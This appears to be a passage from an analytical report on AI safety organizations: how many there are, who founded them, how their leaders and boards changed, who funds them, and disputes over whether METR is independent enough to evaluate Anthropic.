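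The text of the analysis gives 70 technical and 49 other organizations, but its tables list 69 and 45. Six appear in both tables, which leaves 108 separate organizations with 1,118 staff, 25 of them at groups that had closed. One of the six is MIRI, the field's oldest organization. The tables list its technical work as ending in 2024 and its advocacy work as starting that year, so taking the second date as its founding date would wrongly count it as a new organization.

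Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

Larger omissions could change the networks' shares. The reader from CHAI pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, as were researchers who work on safety without belonging to an organization that uses the term. The list also omits DAIR, Humane Intelligence, MLCommons, the Partnership on AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group that a former congressman founded. That group had 34 employees by spring 2026, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), and only two organizations in McAleese's non-technical table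 have more. These gaps make the list a poor sample of people from outside the effective altruist and rationalist networks.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and calculated that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the new version included more organizations and used a simpler model, which assumes that each organization has always been its present size. For example, the model counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff from 2010 onward. It estimates about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembered no more than 30. The list can therefore show when organizations began, but not how many people each network employed in earlier years.

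### Bounds for the longer list

McAleese didn't record the founders' backgrounds, and public records don't have enough information to classify most of the 108 organizations. Eight have an established link under the narrow rule. MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities and the Center on Long-Term Risk are part of the two networks. Redwood, METR, Constellation and the AI Futures Project qualify through their founders. Redwood created Constellation, and the AI Futures Project's founder had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

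Ten others count as unlinked. Four are government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, the British research agency ARIA, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The other six are CHAI, AI Now, Encode, LawZero, Virtue AI and GovAI, which is included because FHI is treated as academic. That leaves 90 unclear, so the linked share is between 8/108 (7%) and 98/108 (91%).

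The broad rule adds eight established links: ARC, Apollo, CAIS, GovAI, Epoch, CHAI, LawZero and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that the Georgetown center opened in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Seven organizations remain unlinked, and 85 remain unclear.

| Group counted | Total | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
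|---|---|---|---|
| All organizations | 108 | 7% to 91% | 15% to 94% |
| Started before 2023 | 60 | 10% to 93% | 20% to 97% |
| Started in 2023 or later | 48 | 4% to 88% | 8% to 90% |
| All staff | 1,118 | 9% to 80% | 22% to 86% |

These ranges are too wide to support an estimate for the field. The minimums are lower for newer organizations, which have had less time to attract journalists, critics and people who write timelines. But the ranges overlap almost completely, so effective altruism's share of new organizations could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. The eight central cases can't show a trend either, because only METR and Apollo date from 2023 or later.

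The longer list does show that governments became important founders. All four government bodies began in 2023 or later, and by McAleese's estimates they have 136 staff, or 31% of all staff at organizations founded in that period. Governments aren't one of the four networks, so a count of only those four would miss a major source of the field's recent growth. Some of these bodies' staff may have come from the four networks, but the list doesn't record that.

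### Counting people instead of organizations

An organization with 40 employees should arguably count for more than one with four. By McAleese's figures, the eight central organizations have 154 staff, including 40 at GovAI, 31 at METR, 25 at Epoch and four at ARC.

Counting people instead of organizations raises the narrow rule's minimum only slightly, from 25% to 27%. The maximum falls from 88% to 74%, because GovAI is the largest of the eight and counts as unlinked if FHI is classified as academic. If FHI is classified as effective altruist, GovAI's staff count as linked and the minimum becomes 53%. Whether a majority of the staff work at organizations with an established link therefore depends on how FHI, a closed Oxford institute, is classified.

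How FHI is classified also greatly affects the four-network count. Organizations with an effective altruist founder employ 29% of the staff if FHI counts as purely academic, and 71% if it also counts as effective altruist. The academic share is 80% either way.

Staff counts can also mislead, because they can include the same person several times and may leave out contractors. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, based on several weeks spent mapping the field for MATS, mentions one funder who was listed in a senior position at four organizations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was also hard to count because it managed expenses for 26 research groups and worked on other risks besides AI. Counting organizations avoids some of these problems but gives a one-person project the same weight as GovAI. The notes also mention many groups that had apparently done nothing after putting up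 a website.

### Changing the list

Lists made for other purposes include different kinds of organizations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers from groups including CAIS, FAR AI and GovAI, but also from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a series of academic workshops. That range is sensible for finding papers, but a count of founders based on it would give more weight to industry and universities because they publish a lot.

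The narrower choice of eight organizations is also biased. Adding AI Now, DAIR, Humane Intelligence and MLCommons, none of which has a known link under either rule, gives 12 organizations. The narrow rule's range becomes 17% to 58%, and the broad rule's becomes 58% to 67%, which is still a majority. Adding the Partnership on AI, Encode and Virtue AI brings the total to 15 and lowers the broad rule's range to 47% to 53%, so it is no longer certain that most are linked. The narrow rule's range is then 13% to 47%, so most of the 15 are unlinked if FHI counts as academic. Someone who thinks AI ethics groups and commercial testers belong in the field can accept every classification in the first table and still reasonably reject the statement that most of the field's organizations came out of effective altruism.

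Some conclusions are more secure. Academic experience is the most common founder background among the eight, whether one counts organizations, splits them or counts their staff, and however one classifies FHI. More of the eight had outside support from effective altruist and rationalist bodies than had an established history in either network. None of the lists shows that most organizations had founders who qualify under the narrow rule. If FHI counts as academic, most organizations on the list of 15 did not, and the records for the lists of eight, 12 and 108 are too incomplete to tell.

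## How leaders, boards and staff have changed since founding

Sociologists call the lasting effect of an organization's early conditions "imprinting." The idea goes back to Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*. Stinchcombe noticed that organizations founded in the same period often still resembled one another decades later, after the founders had gone. He thought the original structure might still work well, people with a stake in it might defend it, or an organization with few competitors might survive without changing.

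Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more fully in a 2013 review. In their definition, an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after the surroundings change. They added that an upheaval after founding can open another such period and leave a new imprint on top of the old one.

Each of the eight central organizations has been independent for less than six years, so it is too early to say whether their founding conditions will outlast their founders. But how much an organization's origin still explains about it can change when people from elsewhere replace the founders' circle, leaders change their minds, or control of the board passes to someone else. These changes can happen separately. For example, a founder may stay for years but come to believe something different, or a board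 may replace all its members with people who already knew one another.

### Leaders and boards

The table combines tax filings with the organizations' own pages, so the latest information is more recent for some than for others.

| Organization | First leader | Latest known leader | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Nate Thomas | Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder | Thomas, Christiano and Karnofsky in 2021; Thomas, Shlegeris and Ammon Bartram by late 2024 |
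| ARC | Paul Christiano | Not established | Christiano, Karnofsky and Dewey in 2022; Karnofsky left in April 2023 |
| METR | Beth Barnes | Barnes, still on staff in November 2026 | ARC's board at first; Adam Gleave was a director in 2024 |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Hobbhahn, no change known | Rethink Priorities' board at first; its own since 2026 |
| FAR AI | Adam Gleave | Gleave | Gleave, Berzins and Bernath in March 2025; Bri Treece joined later |
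| CAIS | Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks | Hendrycks, Zhang and Kvist in 2022; no later list found |
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe | Ben Garfinkel, from the original Yale group | Five advisers in 2021; no later list found |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla | Sevilla | Rethink Priorities' board at first; four officers of its own by late 2024 |

No outsider is known to have taken the top job at any of the eight organizations. Barnes's current title is unclear, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of AI abilities, lists her as a contributor.

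Redwood's changes are the best documented. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Christiano left the board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left in November. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had also become a director. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her as the leader of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety, so someone with influence over Redwood's main source of funding still had a vote on its board.

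Cotra left the board in August 2024. The remaining directors were Thomas, Shlegeris and Bartram, none of whom is known to have worked for Open Philanthropy at the time. This gave two of Redwood's founders, Thomas and Shlegeris, majority control of the board. In 2021, Thomas had been the only insider among three directors. The filing gives only Bartram's name, so it is unclear whether Bartram was new to the field or an old friend of the founders.

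Redwood's change of chief executive was less of a break, because Thomas stayed on as chair of the board. The 2022 filing already lists him as chairperson and president, and Shlegeris first appears as chief executive in the 2023 filing. That year Thomas earned $183,333 from Redwood and $91,091 from a related organization, presumably Constellation, the shared office he now runs. The two founders seem to have divided the work as the office became a separate organization.

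Most of Redwood's early employees left. Of the nine people whose pay was listed in its 2022 filing, only Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt were still drawing salaries by 2024. The person in charge of its research had been there since 2021, which may have limited how much new researchers could change the organization's habits.

GovAI's new leader also came from its founding group. Its advisers' roles elsewhere changed more. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board in November 2023, and Cotra has since left GovAI's largest funder. Such departures can weaken an organization's outside ties even if its advisers stay the same.

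### Where METR's staff came from

In August 2026, Greenblatt was still Redwood's chief scientist when he worked with two METR employees on the investigation of OpenAI's agents. By November, he and Cotra were both on the technical staff of METR, which listed 27 people. Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit, also lists him as a board member in *Ryan Greenblatt*.

According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024 and contributed to its strategy for AI giving in 2025. She has now been a grantmaker, a director of one grantee, an adviser to another and an employee of an evaluator. Both moves brought METR experienced people from the network that had supplied its first advisers, but did little to widen the range of backgrounds there.

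Two other recruits came from AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, and International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Benton thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. His criticism is some evidence that former employees will not be lenient toward the company they left, though he had just resigned over the issue.

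Hiring from industry isn't a new direction for METR either, because Barnes came from DeepMind and OpenAI. METR was founded by people from AI companies with help from people around Open Philanthropy, and in 2026 it was still hiring from both groups. Imprinting would predict this, but so would METR's need for rare skills. The hiring pattern alone therefore can't show that METR's origin caused it.

After Cotra joined METR, an online exchange addressed how much the organization depends on the existing community. Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before it hired them. A critic went through the staff page and named 14 people, including Barnes, who had been involved in the field for years. Lawrence Chan had worked at Redwood and ARC, and Hjalmar Wijk had held summer fellowships at both MIRI and FHI. Kit Harris had spent seven years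 at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

Barnes accepted that her first statement was too strong but defended the main point. Many of the 14 had been students, part-time contributors or grantmakers, and METR had not taken them from full-time research jobs. Counting only people who left full-time jobs is a sensible way to test whether METR was depriving other safety projects of researchers, which was Barnes's question. The critic's list is more useful for judging whether METR recruits from one community, because a fellowship at MIRI or a job at Longview is a tie to that community whether or not the person did technical work.

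Staff have also moved from the nonprofits to the companies. In the same exchange, Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who had years of experience in technical safety, but said about two of the names might be wrong. Four of them, Daniel Ziegler, Tao Lin, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger, appear in Redwood's filings. A METR researcher left for OpenAI after about 1.7 years because they thought it was a better place to study whether AI was close to improving itself. The researcher still advised most research engineers to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

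It is hard to say whether a researcher who moves from Redwood, a nonprofit, to Anthropic, an AI company, has left the network. The researcher may find several former colleagues at Anthropic, and many people who share the same worries about AI. A count based on employers would record a departure even if the researcher's friendships and beliefs had changed very little.

### Christiano's and Karnofsky's later posts

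Christiano went from ARC to the US government. At the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he worked on evaluating advanced models and reducing their risks. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, later appointed him to its board. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

Christiano joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan. Both men founded or co-founded outside safety organizations, and they now oversee safety at a company whose models outside groups test. Supporters can reasonably say this gives two well-informed people some authority over OpenAI, while skeptics can answer that two of the people best able to criticize the company from outside now share responsibility for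 what it does.

Christiano remained a senior technical adviser to the government but agreed to stay out of all its OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Giving up evaluations is the greater loss, because evaluating models had been a large part of his work. This addresses the conflict of interest, but it also removes an experienced evaluator from the government's evaluations.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, partly because he was no longer doing much grantmaking. He now works at Anthropic. He had given up his board seats at ARC and Redwood before he joined Anthropic, so his move didn't put an Anthropic employee on either board.

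Christiano had led a team at OpenAI before founding ARC, so his later post was a return to a former employer. Karnofsky had no earlier job at an AI company, and his career has moved further from where it started. Neither move is much evidence about ARC or Redwood today, because a director who leaves doesn't tie the organization to his new employer.

### The dispute over Mechanize

In spring 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practice the tasks people do at work. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy", as soon as possible. Epoch later wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left, so a fourth person must have gone too.

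The announcement angered many effective altruists and people in AI safety, who had thought of Epoch as part of their own effort. Now one of its founders was starting a company, Mechanize, to speed up the technology they feared. Critics suspected that Mechanize would use skills, and perhaps tests, that Epoch had developed with safety donors' money. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished its former staff luck, which some readers took as an endorsement.

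One critic made a more careful version of the complaint, about Epoch's donors. Early in 2023, Epoch had asked for money to cover its work through September 2025. The critic asked whether Epoch would owe any of it back if its outlook changed in the meantime, and compared it to a progressive campaign group that shouldn't keep spending progressives' donations after becoming moderate. But the critic acknowledged that the comparison was weak, since Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts and received them.

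Defenders of Mechanize doubted that there had been any betrayal. Barnett had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk for some time, and nobody identified a promise that the founders had broken. If there was no betrayal, the critics' objection was only that the company was a bad idea. One defender disclosed that they had invested in Mechanize.

Jaime Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but the argument soon turned to his own views. He wrote that he had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster development. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry that a few people might gain too much power or that humans might gradually lose influence. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%.

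Sevilla also wrote that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI, and that a ten-year delay could matter a great deal for older relatives. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the bad outcome a hundred times less likely. He did not think anyone actually faced this choice.

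Some readers thought this broke with the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, which many effective altruists regard as central. Others answered that hardly anyone in the movement loves strangers as much as family. Faster AI would help or harm Sevilla's relatives in the same way as everyone else now alive, so he was in effect putting living people ahead of future ones. Many people, including some effective altruists, hold that view.

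People also disagreed about whether Sevilla still cared about catastrophic risk. One critic pointed to his refusal to give up much to reduce it. A defender replied that someone who estimates a 15% chance of disaster and works to inform the public about AI plainly does care, and that people can have more than one goal. The two sides disagreed about how much a person must be willing to sacrifice before concern about a risk counts as a motive, so the dispute can't be resolved using Sevilla's numbers.

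That June, Sevilla wrote in an article for Epoch AI that its mission was to improve public understanding of where AI was heading. He said its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for society, and the organization was "decidedly neutral on this question". It would take on projects that might speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose was to inform the public. He also wrote that Epoch was not "a company incubator", and that staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there might have to pay a fair price for it.

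The article gave Apollo Research and Mechanize as examples of what people did after Epoch. Two of Epoch's co-founders had left to start organizations with very different aims. Epoch's sponsor and main funder were both close to effective altruism, but knowing this would have been little help in predicting what its founders would do three years later.

Sevilla's statements also make him the clearest case among the eight of a leader whose opinions changed while he kept his job. Epoch seems to have kept its founding methods more than its founding beliefs. It still collects data on AI models and publishes the trends, much as the volunteers did in 2021. People on both sides use the results, and *AI 2027* uses them too, although Sevilla rejects its forecast.

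### The Center for AI Safety and *AI Frontiers*

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is the strongest candidate for an organization that has moved away from effective altruism. Its chief operating officer, Josué Estrada, was hired from the same position at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to CAIS, Estrada had earlier been chief operating officer of Salesforce.org and had worked at Gap, DHL and Procter & Gamble. None of these jobs was in the effective altruism movement. One of his tasks at CAIS was to build long-term relations with donors, which could give it a wider choice of funders. But he did not replace Hendrycks, who was still executive director.

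The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also launched a magazine, *AI Frontiers*, in April 2025, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter 51*. CAIS supports the magazine, which accepts submissions from experts in many fields, according to the magazine's *About* page. Its articles therefore don't necessarily represent the charity's own position, though Hendrycks was one of its authors in September 2026.

His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues against total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of happiness minus suffering across all beings that can feel, with no special weight for humans. If AI systems could feel, and could get far more happiness than people from the same amount of electricity, this view would imply that the best use of resources is to run as many happy AIs as possible, even if humans had to go without.

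Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. He accepts that utilitarians at AI companies may not want humanity to die out. But he worries that if voters decided to keep humans in charge of AI, a utilitarian who expected AIs to govern better might release a system capable of taking over, and accept some risk of extinction.

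Hendrycks quotes estimates by Andrew Critch, who founded SFF, to show that such people have influence. Critch guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also writes that people from effective altruism hold the main alignment posts at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that Anthropic has the most utilitarians. He wants the US government to eventually keep them from guiding AI development. As an alternative, he proposes "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected.

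The philosophical part of the argument is stronger than the evidence about people. Total utilitarianism has trouble explaining why humans should keep resources that other beings could enjoy more. But Critch's percentages are guesses, and much of the remaining evidence is about marriages and a house that Dario Amodei and Karnofsky shared in 2016. Living with a utilitarian, or working on alignment after years in effective altruism, doesn't show that a person is willing to risk everyone's death.

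Effective altruists also objected to the philosophy. One wrote that disliking the conclusions of impartiality is a weak reason to reject it, since slaveholders would have disliked them too. Another asked whether caring more about those one is connected to would justify favoring one's own sex or race.

Hendrycks had already distanced himself from effective altruism in 2023, so the essay mostly repeats an old disagreement in harsher terms. He still fears extinction, as Bostrom does, but now thinks some of Bostrom's readers could help cause it.

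In November 2026 the magazine published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The charity behind the magazine got most of its early money from effective altruist grantmakers.

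## How funders and legal forms have changed since founding

Open Philanthropy gave early money to Epoch AI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and to METR through its parent, ARC. Since then, METR has found a wide range of donors, and Apollo has become a company with investors. Epoch and Redwood still depend on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

| Organization | Legal form | Main early funder | Latest large funding known |
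|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Project of ARC, then its own charity | ARC's donors | About $17 million through the Audacious Project, 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Project of Rethink Priorities, then its own nonprofit | Open Philanthropy | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, October 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Its own charity from the start | Open Philanthropy | A reported $36 million from Coefficient Giving |
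| Apollo Research | Project of Rethink Priorities, then a public benefit corporation | Open Philanthropy | Seed round led by 50Y, announced January 2026, amount undisclosed |

### METR's donors and its rules

The Audacious Project, based at the conference nonprofit TED, brings wealthy donors together to back a few large projects each year. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, though the announcement doesn't show which of them paid for Canary. METR's share exceeded its total 2024 income of $13.6 million, so the money probably arrived over several years.

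METR now thanks a long list of supporters:

- foundations, including Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Sijbrandij and Astralis
- the UK government's AI Security Institute
- pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine many people's gifts and decide where to send them
- donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) recommendations
- individuals, including Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and people from the trading firm Jane Street

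METR also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. The list doesn't include amounts, so a reader can't tell whether METR could easily manage without its largest donor. Its needs have also grown. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

METR accepts no money from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't take gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that employees make through a foundation or charitable account, as wealthy people often do.

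METR used to be less strict about gifts from AI company employees. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. Transluce got 38% of its 2025 revenue from people at Anthropic and OpenAI, a share below METR's old limit.

The stricter rule now prevents METR from accepting potentially large donations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. METR can't accept gifts from the company or its founders. METR also competes with AI companies for staff, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree.

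Pooled funds may leave a gap in the rule. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund and its managers later decide to fund METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift to METR. That removes most of the danger, but METR would still be spending money that came from Anthropic shares.

METR also accepts free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use of their models. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and if METR paid for access, donors' money would go to the company whose model it was testing. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them more like a subsidy. Barnes cited free access as an example of the "conflicting incentives" METR faces.

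### Epoch AI and Redwood still have one main funder

On its donor page, Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The nine grants total $47.8 million, or 96% of the $50.1 million listed, slightly below the 99% share at the end of 2023. The October 2026 grant alone is 45% of the listed total.

Some of the other 4% also came from the same family fortune. SFF's two payments to Epoch in 2026 total $646,000, of which $542,000 was due from Dustin Moskovitz. Adding that amount to Coefficient Giving's grants brings the fortune's share to 97%.

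These percentages cover only listed donations and exclude gifts under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no published amount, and Epoch's paid work. Unlike METR, Epoch accepts contracts from AI companies. Its clients and partners since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Epoch prefers projects that it can publish with full editorial control. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that this will give it more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most.

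Redwood's latest funding is less well documented than its 2021 and 2022 grants from Open Philanthropy, which published its own records of them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If this press figure is right, the grant is larger than the $25.4 million total Redwood received from the funder between 2021 and 2023.

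The funder has had no known representative on Redwood's board since Ajeya Cotra left it in 2024, but it can still decline to renew a grant.

### How Apollo became a company

Apollo Research announced on January 20, 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It planned to continue its research and testing and to add a separate product team, which would start with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy would continue to pay for its governance work and some of its research.

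The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside firm's valuation. The outside valuation was an important safeguard because Apollo's leaders had an interest in the company they were creating. But Apollo didn't publish the price, so donors can't easily judge whether the nonprofit got a fair deal.

Apollo had not decided exactly what would happen to the nonprofit, whose remaining money might support research on scheming or help other evaluators. Apollo says it had told its philanthropic funders that it might become a public benefit corporation and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

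The venture firm 50Y led the seed round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Ralston, who started the safety-focused fund SAIF, also gives to METR and AVERI, so he now supports a nonprofit evaluator, a think tank that promotes audits and a commercial evaluator.

Apollo reserves some board seats, which it calls "mission seats", for independent directors with no ties to the company or its funders. The board began with three seats, the third of which is a mission seat, and if it grows to six, the sixth will be one too. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes at either size, so the other directors could outvote them. Mission directors would still see the company's plans early and could object, or resign publicly if the board ignored them. Apollo was working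 on further protections when it made the announcement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, took the first mission seat. He had risked most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticize OpenAI, which is good evidence that he would speak up. He shares a donor with Apollo, since SFF recommended money for his project in 2024 and for Apollo's work in 2026. A tie to one of Apollo's investors would be more concerning, because investors are the most likely to want profit put ahead of safety.

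Two months before the conversion, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argued that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as they are in older industries. Apollo and METR disagree about this. Customers' fees can grow with the AI industry and make an evaluator less dependent on a few donors, but they also give it a reason to please the companies it tests.

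When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The accusation that METR depends on Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to what its employees have. He named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors governments place in banks, a comparison that made METR's funding a political issue.

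In a post on X on September 14, Bass (2026) called for Congress to investigate. He wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and that the stock had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He claimed that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" because this money pays for METR and the groups around it, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic.

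Bass is right only if Good Ventures owns a large stake in Anthropic, METR depends on Good Ventures for funding, and the prospect of losing it is enough to affect METR's judgment.

The stake is plausible. Moskovitz was among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. In October 2026, the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it would benefit from some of Coefficient Giving's investments, and that some of the gains would pay for mosquito nets (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This supports the claim that Coefficient Giving has an interest in AI companies. The $7.7 billion figure comes from Bass's post and still needs to be confirmed by a filing or another firm source.

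The claim that Good Ventures pays for METR is much weaker. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's donor list. The list includes "many others", so either may have given something, but METR would have little reason to thank smaller donors and leave out its main one. Open Philanthropy did give ARC about $1.5 million in 2022, when METR was still part of ARC.

Coefficient Giving may also have paid METR indirectly more recently. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writes that METR received $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. That would equal almost three-quarters of METR's 2024 income. Gyges suspects that RAND and Coefficient Giving had an unspoken understanding about where the money would go, but admits having no proof. RAND had its own reason to choose METR, because the two were already partners in Canary. Gyges also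 concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient Giving.

Bass overlooked a more direct link between Anthropic's shares and METR. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. METR's donor list includes SFF, whose grants to METR come from Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Schmidt and his wife. Good Ventures' portfolio would matter less than whether Tallinn and Schmidt still own their shares and how much of METR's budget they provide. Austin Chen, who helps run the regranting site Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI.

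Even a large Good Ventures stake in Anthropic gives METR only a weak incentive to be lenient. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Good Ventures would lose about $770 million, by Bass's figures. METR would lose money only if Good Ventures then gave less, the reduction affected a go-between such as RAND, and METR's other donors didn't make up the difference. Staff worried about their budget would probably think first about the donors who pay them directly.

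The same reasoning is more troubling for Epoch and Redwood, which depend directly on Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. A crash in AI companies' value could therefore reduce many safety groups' funding at once, even if none of them had ever softened a report.

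Stan also links Redwood's grant to the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. But according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt did that work on contract to METR. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. If Anthropic shares had influenced the investigation, they would probably have made it too harsh, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

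Bak-Coleman found a similar problem at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in it the year before. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also criticizes the standard for letting evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Requiring disclosure of those stakes would let readers check the claims about Tallinn, Schmidt and Moskovitz without relying on posts.

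### Other doubts about METR, and who raised them

Gyges's more serious objections are to METR's personal ties to AI companies and its lack of power over them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises the disclosure but thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor.

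Bak-Coleman adds that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic, done before the company's stock market listing, was discussing a job at Anthropic. The evaluator still met the forum's employment test, which covers only current jobs. METR disclosed the conflict in its own report, but disclosure doesn't remove the temptation to impress a potential employer.

Anthropic confirmed on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving the promised access. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR refuses money from companies and gifts from their employees, which helps it meet Anthropic's requirement that evaluators be financially independent. Gyges objects that free tokens worth millions of dollars are still a form of payment.

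These critics have different aims. Bass argues that Anthropic's warnings could slow American AI and let China win. Crozier (2026) made the broader complaint about Anthropic's allies in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, in the conservative Washington Examiner. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is part of that group's campaign against what it calls the "censorship industry". It also attacks METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, which is unrelated to METR's funding.

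Gyges, by contrast, wants the government to regulate AI companies and fears that a friendly evaluator will be used as a substitute. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole dispute as an attack by opponents of regulation. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review could cover the size of each donation and the donors' AI holdings, which METR's donor list does not show.
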